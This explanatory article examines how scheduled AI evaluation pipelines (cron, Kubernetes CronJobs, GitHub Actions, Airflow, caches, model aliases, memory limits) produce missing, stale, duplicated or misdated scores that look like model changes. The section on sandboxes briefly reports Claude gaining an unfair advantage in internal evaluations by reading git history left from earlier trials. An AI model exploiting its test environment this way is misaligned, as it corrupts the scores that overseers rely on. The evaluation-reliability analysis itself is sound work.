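# Failures in scheduled AI evaluation pipelines that look like changes in the model

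## What has to work before a scheduled evaluation produces a score?

In an AI evaluation, software gives a model an input and grades the output. A scheduled evaluation starts automatically at set times, such as every night or every hour. Teams plot the scores over weeks to track how the model behaves, but the scores also depend on how well the testing software worked during each run. A failure in that software can therefore look very much like the model getting worse.

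Most of the terms defined here come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The evaluation harness is the program that hands out the tasks, records what the model does, has the outputs graded and adds up the results. A run is one execution of the whole evaluation, and the evaluation pipeline is all the software between the decision to test a model and the published score. Regression suites, Anthropic's term for collections of tasks that a system already handles nearly every time, are natural candidates for scheduling. Teams run them continuously to catch drift, so a drop in the score is supposed to mean that something broke, but the fault may be in the pipeline rather than the model.

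### One night, 200 tasks

An example suite has 200 tasks with one trial each and starts at 02:00. On an ordinary night the model passes 160 of them and the chart shows 80%. Hawk, which the research organisation METR built to run evaluations, is a real pipeline to compare with this one. METR's *Architecture* describes its parts.

At 02:00 the scheduler, the program that starts jobs at set times, launches the run. Every later step depends on the job starting only once, on time, and with the right settings (model and task version). Hawk's part begins just after this, when a person or script submits an evaluation.

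The job then needs a worker, meaning a machine with enough free memory and processing power, and that machine has to keep running until morning. Hawk relies on Kubernetes, a widely used system for placing jobs on a cluster of machines, to assign the worker. If the cluster is full, the job waits. METR's *Debugging Stuck Evaluations* lists both a full cluster and a runner that runs out of memory among the reasons a run stops making progress.

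On the worker, Hawk's runner installs the software that the evaluation needs and starts sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the model can run commands without affecting anything else. To start a sandbox, the cluster has to download a stored image, and the download can fail. The score is comparable with yesterday's only if the model starts with the same files, tools and memory limits. Data left over from earlier trials can raise or lower the score. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of code changes) from earlier trials.

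The harness then calls the model, usually through an API, the interface through which a provider's servers accept requests. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, names bugs and instability at API providers as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models. Harnesses retry failed calls, which helps with short outages but can hide long ones. METR describes a request on its 45th retry with half an hour between attempts, a total of more than 22 hours. A nightly run delayed that long would still be waiting when the next one was nearly due.

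The grader needs a complete answer from the model, but it may receive an empty reply or one that stops halfway. Epoch AI observed both from commercial providers, even though the replies had not reached the length limit. Grading may use a text match, a set of software tests or a second AI model as judge. A judge model requires another API call and must also be unchanged since the previous night's run.

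Aggregation divides the number of passes by the number of trials, so the score depends on which trials are counted. Inspect, the open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stops a run at the first error by default, but a team can choose to tolerate some errors. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives the example of a 10% threshold, and by default Inspect leaves the failed trials unscored. With that threshold, 20 trials in the 200-task suite could go unscored and the run would still finish with the status "success". Inspect prints a warning that some trials failed, but a chart of the scores shows that warning only if whoever built the chart included it.

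The last step is getting the results onto the chart. In Hawk, the finished log file triggers a separate import job, which copies the results into a database. The import can fail even when the evaluation ran without errors, so METR has "Importing samples" as a job state separate from "Complete". Anyone reading the chart is therefore assuming that the newest point came from the newest run.

### Three things a moved score can mean

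Suppose the 80% score falls to 70%. One possible cause is a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, because the developer has retrained or replaced the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a small example. Its engineers ran an automated code reviewer on the code changes behind a bug that had already reached users. Given the necessary code as context, the newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. A single case is little evidence of how much the models differ, but it illustrates how the same test can give a different result when the weights change.

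In a served change, the weights stay the same, but the serving software, the settings or the product around them changes what users receive. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding product, from high to medium. Users complained that it felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision on April 7. The API was not affected, so a nightly evaluation could detect this change only if it used Claude Code with its default settings.

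A measurement artefact comes from the evaluation pipeline alone. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and couldn't be reproduced exactly. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent), the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the fixes.

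A change in how the model is served is a real loss for users even though the model itself is unchanged, and the provider needs to fix it. If the apparent change is an artefact of the test, only the test needs repair.

### Four states of a data point

It helps to check that an evaluation produced a score before asking why the score moved, because four quite different nightly runs can produce similar points on a chart.

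| State | What happened to the 200 trials | What a careless chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | All 200 produced valid answers and none passed | 0% |
| Missing result | The job never started, or every trial ended in a software error | 0%, or a gap |
| Stale result | Nothing new arrived, and yesterday's 160 passes are still in the database | 80% |
| Partial run | 150 trials finished and 120 of those passed | 80% or 60% |

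A true zero comes from the model's answers, but it is still suspect. When a frontier model fails a task in all of many trials, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely explanation.

A missing result is neither a pass nor a fail, and it becomes a false zero only when some piece of software fills the hole with a 0. Inspect keeps the choices apart. In UK AISI's *inspect log*, the reference page for its log tools, one command excludes trials from a finished run's metrics and a different one scores them as empty attempts. (Which of those is right depends on why the trial failed.)

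Stale results are harder to spot because they produce the flat line people hoped to see. AWS's *Best practice 1.2*, part of Amazon's guidance on data pipelines, describes how a pipeline on a fixed schedule may still appear healthy when it has no new source data to process, because it runs without failures. Similarly, an evaluation's charting job can succeed every morning while redrawing the same old score.

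Even well-funded teams sometimes complete only part of an evaluation. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure challenges limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. That is a completion rate (valid outcomes divided by planned trials) of 95.4%. Depending on the results of the 23 missing problems, the score on the full set could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

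An unfinished run can look like several of these states at once. When METR turns on live import, which copies results into the database during a run, the counts of total and completed samples both read 0 until the run ends, and a sample still in progress has the raw status "success". METR added a separate provisional marker so that its own viewer displays "Running", but a custom dashboard that queried only the status column would show the unfinished sample as successful.

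### Why a schedule adds to the exposure

All of this can also happen to an evaluation that someone starts by hand, but then that person is there to notice. Anthropic does not take scores at face value until someone has dug into the details and read some transcripts, the full records of individual trials. Epoch AI makes sure, except in pathological cases, that no errors remain before it reports a score on its benchmarking hub. These checks take hours of skilled work per result. A nightly job produces 365 results a year for each model and suite, and few teams will read transcripts when a score looks the same as yesterday's.

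Comparing scores over time also changes which faults matter. A grader that is always slightly too strict spoils a one-off measurement of how good a model is, but it does less damage to a time series because it lowers every point and leaves most movements visible. Intermittent faults, such as an overloaded provider on Tuesday or a full cluster on Friday, do more damage to a time series because each one creates a step in the line that looks like a change in the model.

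A scheduled job that never starts can't write an error message, so somebody has to be checking for the missing run to notice it. A job that dies midway is nearly as hard to notice. *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, describes the standard practice of collecting metrics during a job and reporting them only on completion, so a job that fails partway provides no statistics. The engineers add that periodic pipelines shouldn't inherently have monitoring problems, but that they have observed a strong association. The chapter covers data processing in general, but the same problem applies to evaluation runs because they are also batch jobs.

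UK AISI explains that in Inspect, an AI evaluation harness, the log keeps the status "started" if the operating system kills the process for using too much memory, because the process never gets to write a final status. After an ordinary task error, the program still exits with code 0, the conventional signal for success. UK AISI's *Control Channel* therefore tells users to check the status fields in the logs rather than the exit code. A scheduler that checks only exit codes would record a nightly run with such an error as successful.

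### What hangs on the result

Companies increasingly want scheduled evaluations to serve as an alarm. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers, and at the worst hour one of them sent 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations at the time did not capture the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic promised in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Engineers lose some time when such evaluations raise a false alarm.

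*PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a system that runs scheduled tests and also automates the response when one fails. It maintains the prompts (written instructions) for customer-service agents built by Yellow.ai, where Chaitanya and Gundakaram work. Each test consists of a scripted customer conversation, a set of mock replies from the company's tools and a list of pass criteria. GPT-4.1 plays the agent and also judges the transcript. PRISM runs the whole suite every day, with an average of 52 tests per agent. If a previously passing test fails, PRISM classes this as a "drift event" and begins a repair. A language model reads the failed transcripts, identifies the section of the prompt responsible and rewrites it, changing an average of 20 to 50 lines per round. The rounds continue until every test passes or the system reaches its limit, which is ten rounds by default. The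 patched prompt then goes to a human operator for review and deployment.

Testing 35 agents daily for three weeks produced 735 runs. Every test passed in 728 of them. The other seven, spread over four agents, triggered repairs that were all finished within 24 hours. Yellow.ai's blog post *Your AI Agent Was Perfect Yesterday. Why Did It Break Today?* presents these as seven occurrences of drift that customers would otherwise have discovered first.

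The seven bad runs may have reflected real changes in the model, but Chaitanya and Gundakaram describe no step that separates an API error from a wrong answer, and no second run of a failing test before the repair begins. Because the tests use mock replies, an outage in a real billing system cannot fail a test. But the agent and the judge both make live calls to GPT-4.1, and the program runs on a developer's own machine, so other outages still could. The released code may handle timeouts and cut-off replies sensibly, but the paper doesn't discuss this. They also count sampling variation, the ordinary randomness of an unchanged model, as one cause of "drift". With 52 tests for each of 35 agents, three weeks of testing produce roughly 38,000 test conversations, so some of the seven bad runs could be due to chance, even with the randomness setting at zero.

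A false alarm can lead PRISM to patch a prompt that had no fault. Suppose a provider fault cuts one reply short, and the judge marks the test as failed. The repair model is supposed to find the section of the prompt that caused the failure, so it picks a section and rewrites it. By the time PRISM tests the new version, the provider has recovered and everything passes, as it would have with the old version. The operator receives a patch with a perfect test record. A record of seven repairs out of seven is therefore consistent with the repairs having worked, but also with some of the faults having gone away by themselves.

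If the operator deploys the patch, a measurement artefact has led to a real change for customers, who now talk to an agent with the same weights but different instructions. The edit may be harmless. Chaitanya and Gundakaram limit repairs to the suspect section because, in their early experiments, rewriting the whole prompt often broke tests that had been passing. Their generated tests covered 91% of the scenarios operators would have written themselves, so a needless edit could still damage behaviour that no test covers. The operator's review is the only check left before the edit reaches customers.

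## How can a scheduled run be skipped, delayed, duplicated or left stale?

A scheduler can skip a nightly run, start it late, start it twice or give it the wrong date. Public accounts of AI evaluations rarely mention these faults, but the makers of general-purpose schedulers document quite precisely when the first three happen. The effects on an evaluation's scores have to be inferred from that documentation.

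### Runs that never start

The oldest of these schedulers is cron, a Unix program that checks a table of commands and times once a minute and launches whatever is due. Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, calls these launches "fire-and-forget" because cron doesn't track a job after launching it. If the machine is off at 02:00, a job due then doesn't launch. A companion program, anacron, records when each job last ran and makes up for missed runs, but only for jobs that run daily or less often, so it can't make up for a missed hourly evaluation.

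Cron can also ignore a job on a healthy machine. In Debian Linux, a script in the folder for daily jobs may have only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in its name, according to the cron manual, *cron.8* (Vixie, 2010). A script called "nightly_eval.sh" in that folder never runs because its name contains a dot. By default, Debian's cron logs only the start of each job, so the log doesn't show whether a job finished or crashed.

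Current versions of cron can handle a job set for 02:30 on the spring night when the clock jumps from 02:00 to 03:00. In cronie, a common version, fixed-time jobs that fall in the skipped hour run immediately, and those in the repeated autumn hour don't run twice. According to *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues, 2013), this rule covers clock changes of less than three hours. Debian's rule is similar, but jobs with a wildcard in the hour or minute field follow the new clock. An hourly suite therefore runs 23 times on the spring day and 25 times on the autumn one, and two of the autumn runs have the same local time. If the results database uses local time as its key, one of them may overwrite the other.

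Older software handled clock changes less reliably. Red Hat's *Why cronie fails to run job scheduled during hour transition* is about jobs set for 02:00 to 02:59 that did not run at a clock change, and its *Why cron job run multiple times instead of running once* is about a job that ran repeatedly after one. Both involve cronie 1.4.4 on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6, which few teams should still be using. Scheduling in UTC avoids the problem because UTC has no clock changes.

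METR's Hawk runs on Kubernetes, a cluster system with its own scheduler, called CronJob. A team can give a CronJob a starting deadline in seconds. Kubernetes' *CronJob* explains that the scheduler skips a run that can't start within the deadline and treats it as failed. If the deadline is shorter than 10 seconds, the job may never start, because the controller (the component that launches jobs) only checks every 10 seconds. With no deadline, a run can start arbitrarily late, but if the controller finds more than 100 missed start times since the last scheduled one, it logs an error and doesn't start the job. A nightly suite would reach that limit after more than three months of misses, an hourly suite after a little over four days, and a suite that runs every five minutes in under nine hours. According to the same source, the limit applies to catching up on missed runs and doesn't stop the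 CronJob permanently.

Some teams switch off their clusters at night to save money. *KEP-19*, the Kubernetes design proposal for CronJob, lists a bug to fix in which scheduled jobs did not run after a cluster was stopped overnight and restarted.

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, is convenient for small evaluation suites because the schedule is stored next to the code. But many users share the service, and according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, scheduled runs can be late when load is high, including at the start of every hour. If load is high enough, the service drops some queued jobs. It is therefore better to schedule a run for 02:17 than for 02:00. Davidovič writes that people at Google commonly set daily jobs for midnight, and that the resulting spikes led the company to extend cron's format so that the system could choose the time.

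In *No assurance on scheduled jobs?*, an undated post on GitHub's community forum, a user describes a workflow scheduled for midnight that had no run for the 18th of the month and no sign of why. Its settings had not changed in 22 days. One user's post can't establish the cause, but someone checking on a skipped run typically sees the same thing, a missing run with no explanation.

GitHub also disables scheduled workflows in a public repository after 60 days without activity, which can easily happen to a finished benchmark that nobody needs to edit. It disables them by default in forks, or copies, of public repositories.

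Staff changes can also stop a schedule. GitHub associates each scheduled workflow with a user account. If a company manages its employees' GitHub accounts centrally, the workflow stops running once its identity system deprovisions that account. Notifications about scheduled runs go to whoever last edited the schedule, who may well be the person who left.

An expired API key or an exhausted model budget has a different effect, because the job starts on time and then its calls fail. Limits on the scheduling service can block the start itself. Above 500 workflow runs in ten seconds, GitHub blocks further runs that webhook events would have triggered, and does not queue them for later. (Webhook events are automatic notices of things like code changes, so this limit matters more to a team that evaluates every code change than to one with a nightly timer.)

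A skipped run leaves a gap in the chart, or no visible sign if the software draws a straight line between the neighbouring points. It hides any fault that came and went between those points, and it can make a gradual change look sudden. If a score falls by one point a night and five nights are missing, the reader sees a six-point drop between two neighbouring results and looks for a single cause. Someone who investigates a week later may find little evidence, because Kubernetes by default keeps only the last three successful jobs and the last failed one.

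### Runs that start late

A late run can still complete all 200 trials without errors. GitHub (2025) reported that on 28 May 2025 a misconfiguration delayed about 19.7% of jobs on one type of machine in public repositories, over about five hours. GitHub's *Some Actions customers experiencing run start delays* (2025) describes a two-hour incident on 10 December that affected about 8% of workflow runs at its peak. All of those jobs eventually completed, so a check that only counts results would have missed the delays.

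A run planned for 02:00 that starts at 10:00 tests the service at a different hour. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) mentions that pass rates on coding evaluations fluctuate with the time of day. Anthropic thinks this is likely because API latency, the delay before the model answers, varies with traffic and incidents. The observation is anecdotal and Anthropic has not measured the effect, so it can't be used to estimate how much an eight-hour delay would change a score. An effect is plausible for agents that work under a time limit, since slower replies leave them time for fewer steps, but much less obvious for short questions with no limit.

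Starting at the same hour every night keeps any time-of-day effect roughly constant, so it mostly cancels out when runs are compared, unless a run is delayed. If the score dips only on the day of a late run, the hour is a likely cause, but the dip may still be real. A provider whose service gets worse under heavy load could look fine at 02:00 every night, and the late run would then be the first to measure what daytime users get. Similarly, a suite that normally runs at a busy hour can miss a decline if it is delayed until a quiet one.

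Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average out the noise. It adds that a model provider can protect its own evaluations by dedicating hardware to them, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

Time zone settings can change the local time at which a run starts, even if nothing delays it. GitHub Actions uses UTC unless the team sets a time zone, so a run scheduled for 02:00 shifts by an hour in local time wherever clocks change for daylight saving. Kubernetes uses its controller's local time zone unless one is specified, so moving the cluster may change when the run starts.

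### Two runs at once

If a run takes longer than the interval between starts, the next run is due before the first has finished. Kubernetes offers three policies for this, Allow, Forbid and Replace, which lead to very different charts. The table applies them to an hourly suite that now takes 70 minutes.

| Policy | What happens | What the chart shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (the default) | Two runs overlap for ten minutes of every hour | A point every hour, possibly affected by competition between the runs |
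| Forbid, no starting deadline | Each run waits for the one before it | Starts slip by ten minutes at a time, and about one run in seven disappears |
| Forbid, 200-second deadline | By the time the first run finishes, the second has missed its deadline | Every second point is missing |
| Replace | Each new run stops the one before it | No new points |

Replace is the most misleading of these because the scheduler launches every job on time, but none runs long enough to produce a score. A dashboard that displays the latest finished result will keep showing the last score from before the suite slowed down.

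Duplicates also occur when every run is short. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a CronJob creates a job only "approximately once" per scheduled time, and in some circumstances it may create two or none. The documentation therefore advises users to make jobs idempotent, so that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. An AI evaluation isn't naturally idempotent, because the model's answers vary and the second run costs as much as the first.

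Davidovič describes how a scheduled job can be launched twice. Google runs several copies of its cron service, and one copy, the leader, launches the jobs. Suppose the leader launches a short job scheduled for 02:00 and crashes before notifying the other copies. If the new leader takes over only after the job has finished, it can't match the completed job to a particular launch, so it launches the job again. Google prevents this by making the scheduled launch time part of the job's identity, so the new leader can match the finished job to the 02:00 launch and doesn't repeat it.

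Evaluation results need the same kind of identity. Suppose that two runs write to one folder and name each file after its task, from 1 to 200. Tuesday's run has stalled with 50 tasks left when Wednesday's run starts. Wednesday's run finishes first, then Tuesday's run resumes and overwrites 50 of Wednesday's files. The folder now holds 200 files and looks complete. If the model passed 80% of tasks in Tuesday's run and 70% in Wednesday's, the combined score would be about 72.5%, which is neither run's score.

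If the database keeps both runs, it has 400 trials for one night, and their average may be accurate. But if the runs competed for the same API allowance or memory, both may have lost trials to errors, which would make that night's result the least reliable even though it has the most data.

Retries create another kind of duplicate. Apache Airflow is an open-source scheduler for data pipelines, and the tutorial workflow in its documentation page *Dag Runs* retries a failed task once after three minutes. That is sensible for a network error, but some teams make the evaluation script report failure when the score falls below a threshold, so that the job turns red. The scheduler then handles a low score like a crash and runs the evaluation again, and the second score replaces the first. If the model has got worse and now misses the threshold half the time, it will miss twice in a row only 25%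 of the time, so the retry hides half of the alarms.

Google generally prefers skipping a launch to risking a double one, such as a newsletter that goes out twice, because a skipped launch is easier to recover from, according to Davidovič. For evaluations of a hosted model, the opposite preference probably makes more sense. A team can delete a duplicate run if it stored the two separately, but it can't go back and measure the model as it was on the day of a skipped run.

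### Thursday's model under Tuesday's date

Schedulers for data pipelines can still run a workflow for dates that have passed. In Airflow, a backfill does this for a chosen range of dates, and the catchup setting makes the scheduler do it automatically for every interval it missed. This works well for sales figures, because Tuesday's sales are still in the database on Thursday, but not for a hosted model, because a call on Thursday reaches whatever the provider is serving that day.

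In the following example, the cluster goes down on Monday afternoon and comes back on Thursday at 09:00. The provider replaces the model on Wednesday at 14:00, and the new version passes 70% of tasks, compared with 80% for the old one.

| Date on the chart | When the run took place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday, 02:00 | 80% |
| Tuesday | Thursday, 09:00 | 70% |
| Wednesday | Thursday, 10:00 | 70% |
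| Thursday | Thursday, 11:00 | 70% |

The chart now places the drop between Monday and Tuesday, at least a day and a half before it happened. Anyone looking for the cause would search the wrong day's changes and rule out Wednesday's replacement, because the score appeared to have fallen before it. The three low points all come from one morning, though the chart makes them look like three days of confirmation. The team knows only that the score fell between 02:00 on Monday and 09:00 on Thursday.

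A backfill can also hide a real change. If the provider's service performed badly on Tuesday and recovered on Wednesday, Thursday's rerun would record a normal 80% under Tuesday's date. The record would then wrongly contradict customers who complained on Tuesday.

Airflow's dates can make results from one day look like results from many. Each run has a logical date, which marks the period it belongs to, not when it executes. If a team clears a failed task so that it runs again, the rerun keeps the original date. With a setting called catchup turned on, the scheduler also creates runs for past periods that were missed. In Airflow's own example, a daily workflow has a start date of 1 December but is switched on on 2 January, and catchup creates 32 runs, one for each completed day. If that workflow were an evaluation, it would produce a month of apparent history from one session with one model.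 Airflow's documentation advises leaving catchup off for any workflow that works on "now" instead of on its assigned interval, which includes an evaluation of a hosted model. Catchup is off by default in current versions, but according to Apache Airflow's *DAG Run* it was on by default in version 2.8, so an older installation may catch up without anyone having asked for it.

Kubernetes can do something similar. If someone suspends a CronJob that has no starting deadline and later resumes it, the missed jobs start immediately. Since version 1.32, Kubernetes has annotated each job with its originally scheduled time. This helps identify duplicates, but a script that files results under the scheduled time will misdate them in the same way. Results should include both the scheduled time and the time the job actually ran, and charts for a hosted model should use the latter.

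Even runs that execute on time can have the wrong date. Apache Airflow's *Timetables* describes trigger timetables, which date a run by the moment it starts, and data-interval timetables, which date it by the start of the period that has just ended. For a nightly job the two dates differ by a day, so a run that starts at 02:00 on Wednesday may be filed under Tuesday. For ordinary cron schedules, Airflow 2 used data intervals by default, while Airflow 3 uses trigger times. The user matthieuauger predicted in a comment on Airflow's issue tracker that the change would confuse many people when they upgraded.

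Suppose a team upgrades on a Wednesday afternoon. Wednesday morning's run has Tuesday's date, and Thursday morning's run has Thursday's date. The chart has no point for Wednesday, although no run is missing. Switching in the other direction is worse, because Airflow skips one run to avoid giving two runs the same logical date, and the skipped run leaves no gap in the chart.

Backfilling is legitimate when the model can't have changed. If a team stores the weights itself and keeps the same serving software and settings, a run on Thursday is a fair substitute for the one missed on Tuesday.

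### An alias that changes during a run

Providers often let customers request a model by an alias such as "latest", which refers to whichever version the provider currently assigns to it. When the provider moves the alias to a new version, every evaluation that uses it switches models without any change to its code. If this happens between two runs, the chart shows a step at the date of the switch, but nothing in the team's settings explains it.

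The switch can also happen while a run is in progress. Suppose the old version passes 80% of trials, the new one passes 70%, and the alias moves after 80 of the 200 trials. The run then records 64 passes from the old version and 84 from the new one, which is 148 out of 200, or 74%. Over three nights the chart shows 80%, 74% and 70%, which looks like a gradual decline even though the model changed all at once. Long runs are more likely to be affected, and a request that keeps retrying for most of a day, as in METR's example, could easily be answered by a different version from the one that answered the requests sent around the same time.

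If the provider offers exact model versions, requesting one avoids the problem. Otherwise, the harness can store the version the API reports, if any, for each trial. Storing it only at the start of the run isn't enough. The same applies to the judge model.

### Old results that look new

A script that finishes without doing anything can leave an old score on the chart. It might look for new transcripts to grade, find an empty folder and exit with code 0, so the scheduler marks the job as successful. The dashboard then queries the database for the most recent score and gets yesterday's. If it queried for this run's score instead, the chart would show a gap.

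A workflow with several steps can also report success when the evaluation has failed. Airflow decides a run's status from its final tasks only, and it counts a skipped task as acceptable. Teams often end a workflow with a cleanup step, such as deleting the sandboxes, that runs even if earlier steps fail. If the evaluation fails and the cleanup works, Airflow marks the whole run as a success. People can also mark a failed task as successful by hand. Airflow provides this mainly for correcting false alarms, but the dashboard shows the task like any other success.

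Repeated scores are weaker evidence of a stale chart than they seem. If each of 200 trials had an independent 80% chance of passing, two nights would have exactly the same score about 5% of the time, and three nights in a row about 0.3%. But in most suites the model passes some tasks nearly always and others almost never, so the score varies less and new runs repeat it more often. Checking the trials' start times and transcripts is a much faster way to identify a stale result, because they will be the same as in the earlier run.

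Caches can make results stale in a less obvious way. To save money, some harnesses store the model's replies and reuse them when the same prompt comes up again. This is useful when a team is rewriting a grader and wants to apply it to the same answers, but it defeats the purpose of a nightly evaluation because the harness grades old answers. The risk is greatest if the cache identifies the model by an alias, because the harness then reuses the old version's replies when it evaluates a new one.

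A partly filled cache makes a real change in the model look smaller. Suppose 150 of the 200 replies come from the cache and 50 are new, and the model's true pass rate has fallen from 80% to 70%. The score will be about 77.5%, so the ten-point drop looks like 2.5 points and may be mistaken for noise. When somebody later empties the cache, perhaps during an unrelated software upgrade, the rest of the drop appears all at once and is wrongly attributed to the upgrade.

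Prompts and datasets can also be out of date. GitHub Actions runs scheduled workflows only from the repository's default branch. If an engineer corrects a faulty task on another branch and tests it by hand, the nightly score won't reflect the correction until someone merges it. Kubernetes applies edits to a CronJob only to jobs that start after the edit, so a long run already under way continues with the old settings. An old dataset can also hide a decline in the model if the tasks that would have revealed it exist only in the new version. If two workers hold different versions, the score may vary depending on which worker picks up the job, even though the model hasn't changed.

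## How do software faults inside a run become wrong scores?

A trial in which the software breaks tends to be scored 0 unless a programmer planned for the failure. The grader checks for a correct answer and doesn't find one in an error message, a half-written file or an empty reply.

### Errors stored as answers

When a provider can't handle a request, it returns an error message, and a harness that doesn't check for errors may store that message as the model's answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found an extreme case in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks and ten models. One benchmark, SecEval, limits each reply to five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is enough for a few multiple-choice letters. But the Azure service they used to reach GPT-5.4 accepts no limit below 16 tokens, so it rejected all 2,189 requests.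 The harness stored the error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. When the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

A check that only counted stored answers would have found nothing missing. The score also isn't exactly zero, so it looks more like a very weak model's score than the result of 2,189 failed requests. In a scheduled evaluation, the score could collapse the same way overnight if a provider raised its minimum and the harness kept sending the old value.

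Connections can also drop in the middle of a trial. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared four scaffolds, including one they built, on 18 office, research and programming tasks with each of four open models, for 72 trials per scaffold. For the agent-mini scaffold, the runner (the script that starts each trial and records how it ended) logged eight trials as completed although the connection to the model server had dropped. The scorer checks only the files in the working directory, so its scores don't distinguish a lost connection from poor work. Wang and Huang note that a task that never started gets the same zero as a task the model got wrong.

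The length of a trial helps to distinguish a software fault from a weak model. With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 trials of the three rival scaffolds stopped within two minutes, although each was allowed at least 90, and 31 of the 54 scored zero. A short trial doesn't prove that the software failed, because a weak model may also give up early. A scaffold called opencode used no tools in 21 of its 72 trials. Wang and Huang suspect that opencode treats a starting state it can't resolve as a finished task, but they haven't checked its code.

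Trials like these can change a ranking. With the largest model, agent-mini scored zero on 14 of 18 tasks, and its median trial lasted 27 seconds, compared with 438 to 890 seconds for the other scaffolds. Wang and Huang attribute this to a failed integration and draw no conclusion about agent-mini's quality. But the trials still count towards its overall mean of 0.405, the lowest of the four scaffolds. Excluding the largest model raises agent-mini's mean to 0.510 and moves it above opencode, partly because opencode loses its unusually good results with that model.

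### Containers that run out of memory

Agents that write and run code need a container with its own memory and processors, and the system kills the container if it uses too much memory. Anthropic measured the effect of these limits in its February 2026 study of infrastructure noise, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent solves technical tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal.

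Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Container software has two settings for these resources: a guaranteed amount and a hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster had set both to the recommended amount, so even a momentary spike in usage could end a trial. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of cluster errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Anthropic noticed this while investigating why its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers use a different service, which lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

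Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The table shows the three configurations for which Anthropic published numbers.

| Resources allowed | Trials lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
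| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The fall in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the change in the score could easily have been. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the configuration had no effect.

In a suite of 200 trials, the same error rates would mean about 12 crashes at 1x and about 4 at 3x. The extra memory would therefore let seven or eight more trials finish, though not necessarily pass. According to Anthropic, most of the trials that crashed at 1x would have failed and scored zero even without the crash, because the agent was exploring when it hit the memory limit and had never been on its way to a correct solution.

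The scores alone are weak evidence for this explanation. The extra memory rescued 3.7% of trials, and the score rose by about 2 points, which would suggest that roughly half of the rescued trials passed. But the noise is large enough that the true share could be anywhere from none to all. Anthropic's statement that it observed this pattern in its data is better evidence, although the company doesn't publish a count.

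Between 3x and no limit, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer hit an error had passed, around 2 points of that rise must have come from trials that had ended without an infrastructure error under the tighter limit. With more memory, the agent could install large packages, start memory-intensive processes and run demanding test suites. The limit had made the test harder without producing logged errors, so a team that watched only its error rate would have missed more than half of this effect. If that team gave its cluster much more memory after a bad week, it might also think the model had improved.

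Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount of memory and the hard limit separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended figure kept the difference within noise. However, memory above the guarantee is available only if the machine has some to spare, so the same scheduled suite may get less on a busy night.

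The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs from open-source projects. Anthropic varied the memory up to five times the baseline on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose with memory, but only by 1.54 points overall, and Anthropic gives no significance test. It had expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. On Terminal-Bench, the effect had the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size. Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

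Memory faults also tend to affect many trials at once. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations warns that trials that fail because of the same environment limitation are not independent. Suppose one machine has too little memory, which causes 20 of a suite's 200 trials to fail, 16 of which would have passed. The score drops from 80% to 72%. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the score would be about 2.8 points, and an 8-point drop would look far too large to be chance. A standard statistical test that assumes independence would therefore indicate a real decline, even though the drop came from one machine's lack of memory.

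### Trials that run out of time

An agent may run out of time because it works slowly, repeats the same steps, or waits on slow replies from the provider's servers, and the harness records a timeout in each case. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to decide what to do with such trials when they audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and analysed why agents failed.

The paper's appendix on agent failures describes a cautious method. The researchers kept a trial only if they could interpret its final state as the agent's own result, which meant a pass, a finished but wrong answer, or a timeout while the agent was working. They removed the other trials, about 27% of the total, which ended in errors such as crashed runners, provider interruptions, failed logins, crashed sandboxes and setup timeouts.

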